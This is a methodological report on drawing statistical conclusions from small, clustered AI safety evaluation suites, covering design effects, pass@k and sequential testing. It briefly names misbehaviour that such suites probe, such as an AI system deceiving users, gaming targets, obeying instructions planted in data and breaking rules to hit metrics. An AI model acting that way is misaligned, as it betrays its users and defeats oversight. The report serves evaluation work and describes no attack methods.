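# Drawing reliable safety conclusions from many small, noisy evaluation suites

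## What small evaluation suites contain and what is claimed from them

A safety evaluation tests an AI system for abilities or behaviour that could cause harm. Some look for dangerous capabilities, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others look for misaligned behaviour, where a system works against the intentions of its users, for example by deceiving them or gaming a target they set. Developers publish the results in system cards or model cards, the reports that accompany new models. Auditors draw on such results when they advise on deployment, and regulators have begun to write them into risk assessments (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*).

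Many of these evaluations are small. The evaluator has a collection of short tests with a handful of questions each, and runs the system through them once or a few times. The score then depends partly on the system and partly on luck, because different questions or another run could have produced a different score. Someone must still decide from the score whether the system has a capability, and it is hard to know how much to trust the score.

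### Suites, tasks, items and attempts

In this report, a suite is a set of tasks that evaluators run together to test for one capability or behaviour. A task is a group of related items that share a template, an environment, a source or a skill. An item is one scored question or problem, and an attempt is one run of the system on one item. Published papers use these words differently (many call a single item a "task"), so their counts need to be converted to these terms.

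AgentHarm tests whether an AI agent, a system that can use tools and take actions, will carry out harmful requests such as fraud. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentHarm has 110 base requests in 11 categories of harm, and that variants bring the total to 440. Each base request is therefore a task with four items. A system that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the other three, so the 440 results hold less information than results from 440 unrelated requests would.

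Attempts form the lowest layer. AI systems usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same agent often succeeds on one run and fails on the next under identical conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes research that ran every item five times for this reason. Extra attempts measure only how the system does on the items in the suite, while evaluators usually want to know how it would do on items outside it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalizes this by treating an evaluation's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions.

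A scorer, often another AI model, then decides whether each attempt counts as a success. This decision can affect the result more than anything else in the data, and confidence intervals don't correct for a scorer that counts the wrong thing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran the scorers of several safety benchmarks on the same stored answers. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scorer judged 97% of answers unsafe, while a stricter scorer from another benchmark judged about 12% unsafe.

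The table gives the sizes of some real suites. The first five rows use counts from Li and colleagues. The last is a private test that the developer Anthropic used for its Claude Opus 4 model, as described by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

| Suite | What it tests | Groups | Items | Items per group (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
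| AgentHarm | Carrying out harmful requests | 110 base requests | 440 | 4 |
| ToolEmu | Harmful mistakes with software tools | 36 toolkits | 144 | 4 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe actions of several kinds | 349 environments | 2,000 | 5.7 |
| AgentDojo | Obeying malicious instructions hidden in data | 97 tasks | 629 | 6.5 |
| ODCV-Bench | Breaking rules to hit a performance target | – | 40 | – |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Knowledge of biological weapons | Undisclosed | 33 | – |

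A suite with hundreds of items can still have only four to six in each group. The total can also overstate a suite's variety when items reuse the same parts. InjecAgent, which tests resistance to planted instructions, has 1,054 cases, but they come from pairing each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacker tools.

These suites contain few items because good items are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts that law students and experienced attorneys built at an estimated cost of about $2 million. FrontierMath needed more than 60 mathematicians to produce around 300 problems, which are spread over 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Running the tests also costs money. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark for agents that curate biological databases, explains that an agent may take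 many steps in a simulated environment and call a paid model at each one.

Evaluators also limit which questions they share, because published questions can leak into the training data of later models and give those models the answers, and because some questions about weapons are hazardous in themselves. As a result, outsiders can neither inspect the existing questions nor add new ones. A reader who learns that a suite has 33 questions cannot tell whether they cover 33 separate pieces of knowledge or a few pieces tested in several ways.

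### Two kinds of claim, two ways to be wrong

A presence claim states that the system has a capability or shows a behaviour at or above a stated rate. An absence claim states that the rate is below a stated margin. The margin is needed because no finite number of items can show that a rate is exactly zero. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists both kinds, as threshold-crossing and threshold-absence claims, among the main types, and notes that developers use them to justify releases. It also separates scores from claims. Getting from "the model refused 94% of harmful prompts" to "the model is safe enough to release" requires an argument that 94% suffices.

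That argument is easier to trust if the evaluator commits to it in advance. *STREAM*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for evaluators to report which results would rule a capability in or out. Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the standard and found that none gave concrete conditions under which its conclusions would be false.

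A wrong presence claim is a false alarm. It can delay a release or lead a developer to add safeguards that make a harmless model less useful. A regulator who acts on it restricts a product for no benefit and will have a harder time persuading people to take the next warning seriously. A wrong absence claim is a miss. The developer then releases a system without the safeguards it needed, with the regulator's approval, and may learn of the problem from an incident. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall it.

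A false alarm directly hurts the developer through delay and lost sales, while much of the harm from a miss falls on the public. A regulator therefore has good reason to weigh the two errors differently than the company it oversees does, and no statistical method can determine how either should weigh them.

Either claim also holds only for the suite that supports it. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Agreement was 0.10 on a measure where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some disagreement was to be expected because the four benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, but a good result on one is still weak evidence of a good result on another.

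### The statistical vocabulary

A system that succeeds on 10 of 200 items has a measured success rate of 5%, but it might have succeeded on 7 or 14 of another 200 items of the same kind. The standard error measures how much the rate typically varies from one such set of items to another. For a rate *p* from *n* independent items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 1.5 percentage points here.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range of plausible values. The most common 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 2.0% to 8.0%. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true value. The share that actually do is called the coverage. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage on simulated data sets whose true rate they knew. With 100 items, the common method had a coverage of 92.5%, so its intervals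 missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of the expected 5%.

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data might contradict. For a single task with five items, the null might be that the true success rate is 5%. The evaluator picks a rule for calling the result significant, say two or more successes out of five. The rejection rate is the share of tests that come out significant, and it is called the size when the null is true. The size of this rule is 2.3%. By convention a test should have a size of 5%, but that isn't possible here with five items, because counting even one success as significant would raise the size to 23%.

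Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated effect is real. If the true rate were 20%, four times the null value, the two-successes rule would detect it only 26% of the time. An evaluator who found nothing significant on one such task would therefore have learned very little.

### How often published evaluations use any of this

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller assessment, scored 24 benchmarks and also found that most did not report statistical significance.

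According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the 16% figure means that many comparisons lack the analysis a strong claim would need, not that every other reported difference is noise. The review covers only conference papers, so it excludes tests that companies build and run privately, such as the 33 bioweapons questions.

Reporting looks better in a later survey, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), which sampled papers from 2024 to 2026 that compare AI systems using another AI model as judge. It put the share reporting any uncertainty at between 46% and 67%. About one in five reported whether the evaluation had run more than once. The two surveys do not establish a trend, because Bean and colleagues looked at a different kind of paper, those that introduce benchmarks.

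Anand also checked how much the missing error bars might matter. The papers included 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, with a median gain of 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Using a panel of judges and a general scoring rubric, Anand estimated that MT-Bench with 30 items and one judge cannot reliably detect a difference below 0.63 points. All 17 gains were smaller than that. Seventeen is a small sample, and the papers' own judges may have been more consistent, but the median gain was only about a quarter of the estimated threshold.

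The best survey of safety tests is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026). It reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals. Almost all (94%) acknowledge uncertainty somewhere, usually in a disclaimer. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, answers "No" to a checklist question on statistical significance. *FlyAOC* lists five influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, that report results without formal intervals, though the omission is more understandable for agent benchmarks because of their running costs.

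Model reports are uneven too. All three that Reed and colleagues studied used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) calls for a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, but it says it judges only the quality of reporting, so a report can comply while describing a badly flawed evaluation. The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance in January 2026, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

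### An invented suite

An invented data set lets us compare methods on the same numbers. The suite has 40 tasks with 5 items each and one attempt per item, which gives 200 results. A success means that the system showed the capability or behaviour in question. The developer has said that a true rate of 5% or more would be a concern. We consider three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Successes in 200 | Where they fall | Observed rate |
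|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Nowhere | 0% |
| B | About 40 | Spread by chance; the true rate is 20% in every task | About 20% |
| C | 10 | 4 in one task, 1 in each of six others | 5% |

Outcome A could lead evaluators to claim that what they tested for is absent. It is unclear how low a success rate 200 failures can establish, and whether 200 is the right number to use if items in the same task tend to fail together.

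In outcome B, the system's true rate is, by assumption, four times the rate of concern on every task. The total would still vary by chance, usually between 29 and 51. Results on single tasks would be far less clear. About 13 of the 40 tasks would show no successes, so someone who read the results task by task could easily conclude that the problem affected only some tasks.

Outcome C averages exactly the rate of concern, 5%, but one task has a success rate of 80% (four of its five items), while the other 39 tasks together have a rate of 3%. If all 200 items were independent with a true rate of 5%, the chance that at least one task would show four or more successes out of five would be about 1 in 800. So the items are probably not independent (the intraclass correlation measures how strongly results within a task are correlated). The system may have one narrow skill, or that task may have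 a flaw that lets almost anything pass. An evaluator has to decide which of these rates the claim is about.

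## Choosing what to estimate and finding where the noise comes from

Outcome C's observed success rate of 5% can be used to estimate several different quantities, and its margin of error depends on which one the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST released in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes two of them. Benchmark accuracy is the system's average success rate on the specific items in the suite. Generalized accuracy is its average success rate on the wider population of similar items that could have been in the suite. Extra attempts at the same 200 items can precisely determine only the benchmark accuracy.

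### Which accuracy a safety claim needs

Sometimes the specific items matter in themselves. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where the aim is to know those questions. Another example is a famous open problem, which is significant for a model to solve even though the sample size is one. The same might be true of a safety evaluation that tests a few specific laboratory procedures that experts regard as the main obstacle to making a weapon.

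Most safety claims are broader claims about generalized accuracy. A regulator who reads that a system cannot break into computer networks wants to know about networks in general, not just the examples in the suite.

The choice changes the error bars. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, plots both accuracies for a selection of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual standard error, which treats each question as an independent draw, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much wider ones than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on these particular questions, yet the evidence did not show that they would differ on similar ones. (Keller and colleagues also fit mixed models, which estimate the variation between questions directly and can give narrower intervals at the price of more assumptions.)

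The theory behind generalized accuracy assumes that the items are a random sample from some population, but nobody draws safety items that way. Experts write the scenarios they can think of, often choosing the most alarming ones. The "population of similar items" is then whatever the same experts would have written with more time. An interval for generalized accuracy accounts for chance variation in which items they wrote, but not for a category of attack that none of them thought of.

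### The average, the worst task and success in several attempts

The evaluator also has to choose how to summarize the results. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses three summaries of results on a fixed set of prompts: the average success rate, the rate on the worst prompt, and the number of prompts whose rate exceeds some threshold. For a set of harmful requests, the worst prompt is the one the system is least likely to refuse.

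In outcome C, the average success rate is 5% and the worst task's is 80%. If the system really has one dangerous skill, the worst task's rate is the one to act on. But the highest of 40 noisy scores is nearly always too high. In outcome B, every task has a true rate of 20%, but there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 40 will show three or more successes out of five. An evaluator who reported the worst task would therefore usually put its rate at 60% or more, at least three times the true rate. The evaluator can correct this by running fresh items from the suspicious task and basing the estimate only on those.

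When a model attempts each item several times, evaluators can estimate pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) estimated both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One coding agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

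Someone trying to misuse a system can usually try again, so pass@5 describes that threat better than the single-attempt rate. A developer who says a model reliably refuses is making a claim about pass^*k*, with refusal counted as success. The single-attempt rate is the relevant one for an agent that takes an irreversible action once.

Data with one attempt per item cannot settle any claim about repeated attempts. The 200 results in outcome B could equally have come from a system with a 20% chance of success on every item or from one that always succeeds on a fifth of the items and never on the rest. With five attempts per item, the first system would succeed at least once on 67% of the items, while the second would still succeed on only 20%.

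With *r* attempts at an item and *s* successes, the standard estimate of pass@*k* is one minus the share of possible sets of *k* attempts, drawn from the *r*, that contain no success. For an item with two successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so its estimated pass@5 is 78%.

### Splitting the variance into tasks, items and attempts

For the average, the noise has three layers. Some tasks are easier for the system than others. Within a task, some items are easier than others. And on a given item, the system succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Suppose that a suite has *T* tasks, *m* items in each task and *r* attempts at each item. If the tasks are independent draws from a large population, the variance of the suite average is

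*V*ₜ / *T* + *V*ᵢ / (*Tm*) + *V*ₐ / (*Tmr*)

Here *V*ₜ is the variance of the tasks' true success rates, *V*ᵢ is the variance of items around their task's rate, and *V*ₐ is the variance of single attempts around their item's rate. The standard error is the square root of the sum. More attempts per item shrink only the last term, more items per task shrink the last two, and more tasks shrink all three.

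What we want to estimate determines which sources of variance to add up. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks and items are fixed, so only variation between attempts counts as noise. If the average rate in the invented suite is 5%, a single result has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Suppose half of this variance is between tasks, a quarter between items and a quarter between attempts.

| What the claim covers | What counts as noise | Standard error |
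|---|---|---|
| These 200 items | Attempts | 0.8 points |
| These 40 tasks, with any similar items | Items and attempts | 1.1 points |
| Any similar tasks | Tasks, items and attempts | 2.7 points |

The ordinary formula for independent items gives 1.5 points, which is almost twice the right figure for a claim about these 200 items but only a little more than half the right figure for a claim about similar tasks.

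In real benchmarks, the variation between tasks can exceed the variation within them by even more. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, ran four language models on the same question-answering test in several languages, so each language can be treated as a task. For gemma2-9B, the standard deviation of scores was 5.05 points between languages but only about 1.2 points within a language. The within-language figure combines the variation from the choice of questions (0.95) and from the randomness of the answers (0.74). For aya-expanse-8B, the standard deviation was 12 points between languages and 1.5 within a language. Measuring only the noise within each language would have missed most of the variation.

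### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much clustering matters. It is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. With tasks as the clusters and one attempt per item, ρ = *V*ₜ / (*V*ₜ + *V*ᵢ + *V*ₐ). It ranges from 0, where two items from the same task are no more alike than two items from different tasks, to 1, where every item in a task gives the same result and one item per task would have been enough.

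If *V* is the total variance of a single result, the task part is ρ*V* and the rest is (1 − ρ)*V*. Putting these into the formula for the suite average gives

ρ*V* / *T* + (1 − ρ)*V* / (*Tm*) = (*V* / *Tm*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The first factor on the right is the variance that *Tm* independent items would have. The second, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

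The invented suite has five items per task. With ρ = 0.5, its design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so its 200 items give about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the standard error is √3 (about 1.7) times what the ordinary formula gives. Adding items to the same 40 tasks cannot raise the effective sample size above 80, which is the number of tasks divided by ρ.

Estimating ρ from a small suite is difficult. Outcome C gives an estimate of 0.27, for a design effect of about 2.1 and an effective sample size of 96. But that estimate depends entirely on the task with four successes. Without it, the other 39 tasks give a value slightly below zero, so they show no sign of clustering. For outcome A, ρ can't be estimated because all 200 results are failures, which leaves no variation to divide up. An evaluator who wants to claim an absence from outcome A has to assume a value of ρ or take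 one from other data.

### Qiu's test on real benchmarks

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, November 2026) tested how well such borrowed values work. Qiu kept the number of items the same, drew them from fewer and fewer tasks, and compared the predicted growth in noise with the actual growth.

The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different details. Here, a template is a task and a variant is an item. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted every problem 64 times. Qiu then simulated many evaluations with 100 problems and 16 attempts at each, drawn from 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates. Qiu knew the true score from the full set of answers and could therefore count how often each kind of 95% interval contained it.

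| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

All four designs have 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty, but the score is about three and a half times as noisy with 10 templates as with 100. The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, so with 10 templates it missed the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates (the cluster bootstrap) greatly improved coverage, but ten templates were too few for it to reach 95%.

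For the second experiment, Qiu used public results from 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from 12 software repositories. Each repository counted as a task, and each simulated evaluation had 40 problems. Clustering was much weaker than in GSM-Symbolic, with a median ρ of 0.034 against a pilot estimate of 0.74. Taking the 40 problems from two repositories raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Even so, the ordinary interval's coverage fell from 0.95 with randomly chosen problems to 0.83 when all 40 came from one repository.

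Resampling whole repositories did worse than the ordinary interval here. Its coverage was 0.91 with eight repositories, 0.82 with four, 0.53 with two and 0.00 with one. With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. A suite with very few tasks contains almost no information about how much tasks differ.

That information has to come from elsewhere, and Qiu took it from pilot data. The GSM-Symbolic pilot used templates from 15 original questions that were not in the test data, and the SWE-bench pilot used the results of ten other systems. Qiu estimated ρ from the pilot and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With 10 templates of 10 variants each, this raised the standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the actual 9.2. Across the concentrated designs, coverage rose to between 0.93 and 0.98 on GSM-Symbolic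 and to 0.94 or 0.95 on SWE-bench.

The repair failed for pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Coverage reached only 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with 10. Qiu suggests two explanations but could not separate them. The pilot may have been too small to estimate ρ for a measure that depends non-linearly on the attempts (its estimates ranged from 0.00 to 0.61), or the simple correction may leave out features of the design that matter more for pass@16. This is a serious gap for safety work, where the question is often whether a persistent user could succeed at least once.

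The simple design effect predicted that going from 100 templates to 10 would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77, but on the test data the factor was 3.52. The 100-template design had used a large share of the available templates, so its score varied less than it would have with an unlimited supply. When Qiu accounted for the finite pool, the prediction rose to 3.49.

The pilot must also be fully separate from the test data. In a first analysis, some pilot templates came from the same original questions as the test templates. This overlap made no difference for a single attempt, but it made the pass@16 correction look better than it was.

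A formula that fits well doesn't prove that shared templates are the cause. On MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, Qiu grouped problems by subject and difficulty, and the correction raised coverage from 0.58 to 0.95. But holding the mix of subjects and difficulty levels constant also eliminated the undercoverage. Evaluators should hold that mix constant first, then look for clustering in what remains.

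In the invented suite, the 200 items would be equivalent to 176 independent items if ρ were 0.034, but only 51 if it were 0.74. Variants of one harmful request are probably more like variants of one mathematics template than like unrelated bugs in one repository, but none of the measurements cited here comes from a safety suite. Qiu also warns that ρ is specific to each pairing of model and benchmark. It mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the systems on SWE-bench, so a value from last year's model is only a rough guide to this year's.

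### How much agents vary from run to run

Qiu's experiments concern noise from the choice of items. Noise between attempts at the same items is easier to measure. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, using two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two levels of randomness. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Across the ten runs of each combination, the standard deviation of the overall score was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points.

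Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero did not remove the noise. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still produce small differences, and an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (pieces of words), and then its wording differed slightly. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

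These figures understate the noise on small suites, because random variation between attempts shrinks as the number of items grows. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 items corresponds to about 5.3 points on 40 similar ones.

They also leave out the choice of items. For the agent that solved 34.4% of the problems, the ordinary formula for 500 independent items gives a standard error of 2.1 points. The measured variation between runs was 1.5 points. Because variances add, the choice of items contributes about another 1.5 points (1.5² + 1.5² is roughly 2.1²). Averaging ten runs would lower the standard error for generalized accuracy from 2.1 to about 1.6 points at ten times the cost, and further runs could not bring it below 1.5.

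In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe the same split with an intraclass correlation. They treat each item as a cluster, so the correlation measures how similar the attempts at one item are. They made 64 attempts at each question for most of their agents. On GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value came from GPT-4o with web search on the hardest questions, where it scored 6.6%. GPT-5 scored 44.2% on those questions, with a correlation of 0.63.

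Mustahsan and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as a sign of poor reliability. A low value can mean that the agent is erratic, but as they acknowledge, it can also mean the items are about equally hard. For example, a system that succeeded 20% of the time on every item of outcome B would have a correlation of zero, even if nothing were wrong with the suite.

The correlation, ρ, also determines how many attempts are needed for a dependable average. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it to compare agent configurations with a target reliability of 0.8, which by the standard formula requires 4(1 − ρ)/ρ attempts. To tell hard items from easy ones, an evaluator would need ten attempts from GPT-4o at each of the hardest GAIA questions and three from GPT-5.

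One formula in the paper by Mustahsan and colleagues would mislead a safety evaluator because it divides by the total number of attempts as if they were all independent. Their sample from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information, had 50 questions, or 3,200 results at 64 attempts each. If attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 38.8, and the 3,200 results carry about as much information as 82 independent ones. A later formula in the same paper includes the variance between questions and gives the right answer.

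They also scored timeouts as wrong answers. That makes sense for judging a product, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it lowers the measured success rate and makes it easier to conclude that the capability is absent.

Even an analysis that separates items from attempts can leave noise out. Analysts usually assume that an agent's successes on an item follow a binomial distribution, like tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. Results that vary more than this are overdispersed. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek modelled results on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Adding a parameter for overdispersion to a model with one ability per agent and one difficulty per item improved the fit markedly on both. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but the standard approaches had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.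 Accounting for overdispersion may therefore undermine a claim that an agent stays below 5% without undermining a claim about which of two agents is better.

### When to add tasks, items or attempts

For estimating generalized accuracy with a fixed total number of attempts, new tasks are the best use of the budget, followed by new items and then repeat attempts. The last term of the variance formula stays the same however the evaluator divides the attempts, while the first two shrink as the attempts are spread over more tasks and items. The next table shows the effect of doubling the invented suite in each of these ways, with the same split of the variance as before.

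| Design | Results | Effective sample size | Standard error at a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks × 5 items × 1 attempt | 200 | 67 | 2.7 points |
| 40 tasks × 5 items × 2 attempts | 400 | 70 | 2.6 points |
| 40 tasks × 10 items × 1 attempt | 400 | 73 | 2.6 points |
| 80 tasks × 5 items × 1 attempt | 400 | 133 | 1.9 points |

Mustahsan and colleagues make a similar comparison between using more items and using more attempts per item. When the variance between items is five times the variance between attempts at the same item, 100 items with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 items with 40 attempts each.

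New tasks usually take more work to create than new items, however. A new cybersecurity task may require a whole simulated network, while another item in an existing network requires only a different target. A long-established result from survey statistics is that if setting up a task takes *c* times as much work as adding one item, the best number of items per task is about √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ). With *c* = 10, that is roughly 2 items when ρ is 0.74, 3 when it is 0.5 and 18 when it is 0.03. Five items per task is therefore reasonable when clustering is moderate, but wasteful when the items are variants of a single template. Qiu found that with ρ at 0.74, doubling the variants from five to ten per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

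In Qiu's worked example, a team has 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. Based on a pilot, the predicted standard deviation is 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with 10, so only the first two options meet the target. Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 tasks. The pilot in the example took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation itself, so a new pilot is worth running only if the team reuses it. Using results from earlier models on the same suite requires no new calls.

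Extra attempts are worth running when the evaluator has used every available item and cannot write more, or when the claim is about these particular items or about pass@*k*. The best balance between new items and repeat attempts can also differ between tasks with the same score. In NIST's analysis, the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, they were more consistent across attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more from question to question. New items would therefore reduce noise more on the table task, while repeat attempts would help relatively more on the logic task.

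Comparisons between two systems are the main exception to the order of priority. If both systems answer the same items, item difficulty largely cancels out of the difference between their scores, leaving mostly noise from the attempts. Wang found, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, that this noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach significance if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one attempt per problem. Pairing the answers by problem and averaging over many attempts lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

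This helps an evaluator who wants to know whether a new safeguard reduced a behaviour, or whether a new model is more capable than its predecessor. It does little to support a claim that one system's rate is below 5%, because without a second system to compare against, the effect of item difficulty doesn't cancel out. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, and the analysis doesn't account for clustering.

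Published safety tests do not always follow this order. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests office agents on 44 scenarios, 24 of them about safety, with five attempts at each. The safety scenarios therefore give 120 results on 24 items. If attempts at the same item have a correlation of 0.5, those 120 results carry as much information as 40 independent ones, and unlimited attempts would raise that only to 48. The scenarios check for several kinds of harm in simulated email, calendar and document services, so writing new ones is laborious, and repeating the old ones is an understandable compromise.

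### Stopping when the results look good

All the calculations so far assume that the evaluator fixed the number of items in advance. Running an agent is expensive, so evaluators may want to check the results along the way and stop once they look clear. This changes the error rates, because every check is another chance for noise to cross the threshold.

Medical statisticians calculated in the 1970s how much repeated testing of accumulating data raises the false positive rate. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulates the chance of at least one significant result when two treatments are identical and each test uses the 5% level. The chance is 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. With unlimited tests it reaches 100%, so a researcher who keeps collecting data until the p-value falls below 0.05 is "predestined" to make a false claim, as *Hypothesis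 testing with e-values* (2024) puts it. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports similar results for pass-or-fail data, with error rates above 8% with two tests and 11% with four.

Peeking at results can undermine a study even when nobody intends to deceive. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a psychology experiment whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion. One reason she gave was that the team had tested people in batches and checked for the effect as they went.

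Peeking produces false alarms for presence claims and can produce misses for absence claims. Suppose a system's true success rate is 5% and a developer runs 20 independent items. The system has a 36% chance of failing all 20. If the developer responds to any success by adjusting the test and running 20 new items, the chance of getting a round with no successes within three rounds is 74%. A report that mentions only that last round would look like good evidence of safety.

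One remedy is a group sequential design, in which the evaluator decides in advance how many times to check the results. Each check uses a stricter threshold than a single test would need, so that the overall error rate stays at 5%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two classic versions. Pocock's uses the same threshold at every check. O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict early on and relaxes later, so with four equally spaced checks, the first threshold is twice as high as the last. In the paper's simulations with pass-or-fail data, one interim check with O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds raised the maximum sample only slightly, from 500 per group to at most 519.

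Planned looks don't suit every evaluation, because an agent test may stop when money runs out or a release date moves. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) explains that fixed schedules are usually impractical for online experiments and recommends confidence sequences instead. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new result, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, but each interval is wider than an ordinary one from the same data.

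The method works like a bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose an evaluator of the invented suite wants to test whether the average rate exceeds 5%. The evaluator starts with a capital of 1 and runs the tasks in random order. After each task, the evaluator multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(*x* − 0.05), where *x* is the share of the task's five items that succeeded and λ is a stake chosen beforehand. If the true average is 5% or less, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level whenever the capital reaches 20.

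With a stake of 5, a task without successes multiplies the capital by 0.75 and a task with one success multiplies it by 1.75. In outcome B, the capital would pass 20 after about eight tasks on average, a fifth of the full suite. Betting on whole tasks also accounts for the clustering, because the method only requires the tasks to be independent of each other. To turn the test into a confidence sequence, the evaluator makes the same kind of bet against every possible rate, in both directions, and keeps the rates for which the capital has stayed below 20.

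In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) apply this to benchmarks with a fixed set of questions. They use the results of earlier models to predict which questions will be most informative and ask those first. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, though the intervals then shrink more slowly. On some data sets, choosing questions at random did better than their more elaborate rules.

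Kher and colleagues instead use a Bayesian method, choosing the next prompt according to how much it should reduce their uncertainty about the number of prompts above a threshold. On two agent benchmarks, this needed 43–44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly across prompts. It gave little advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

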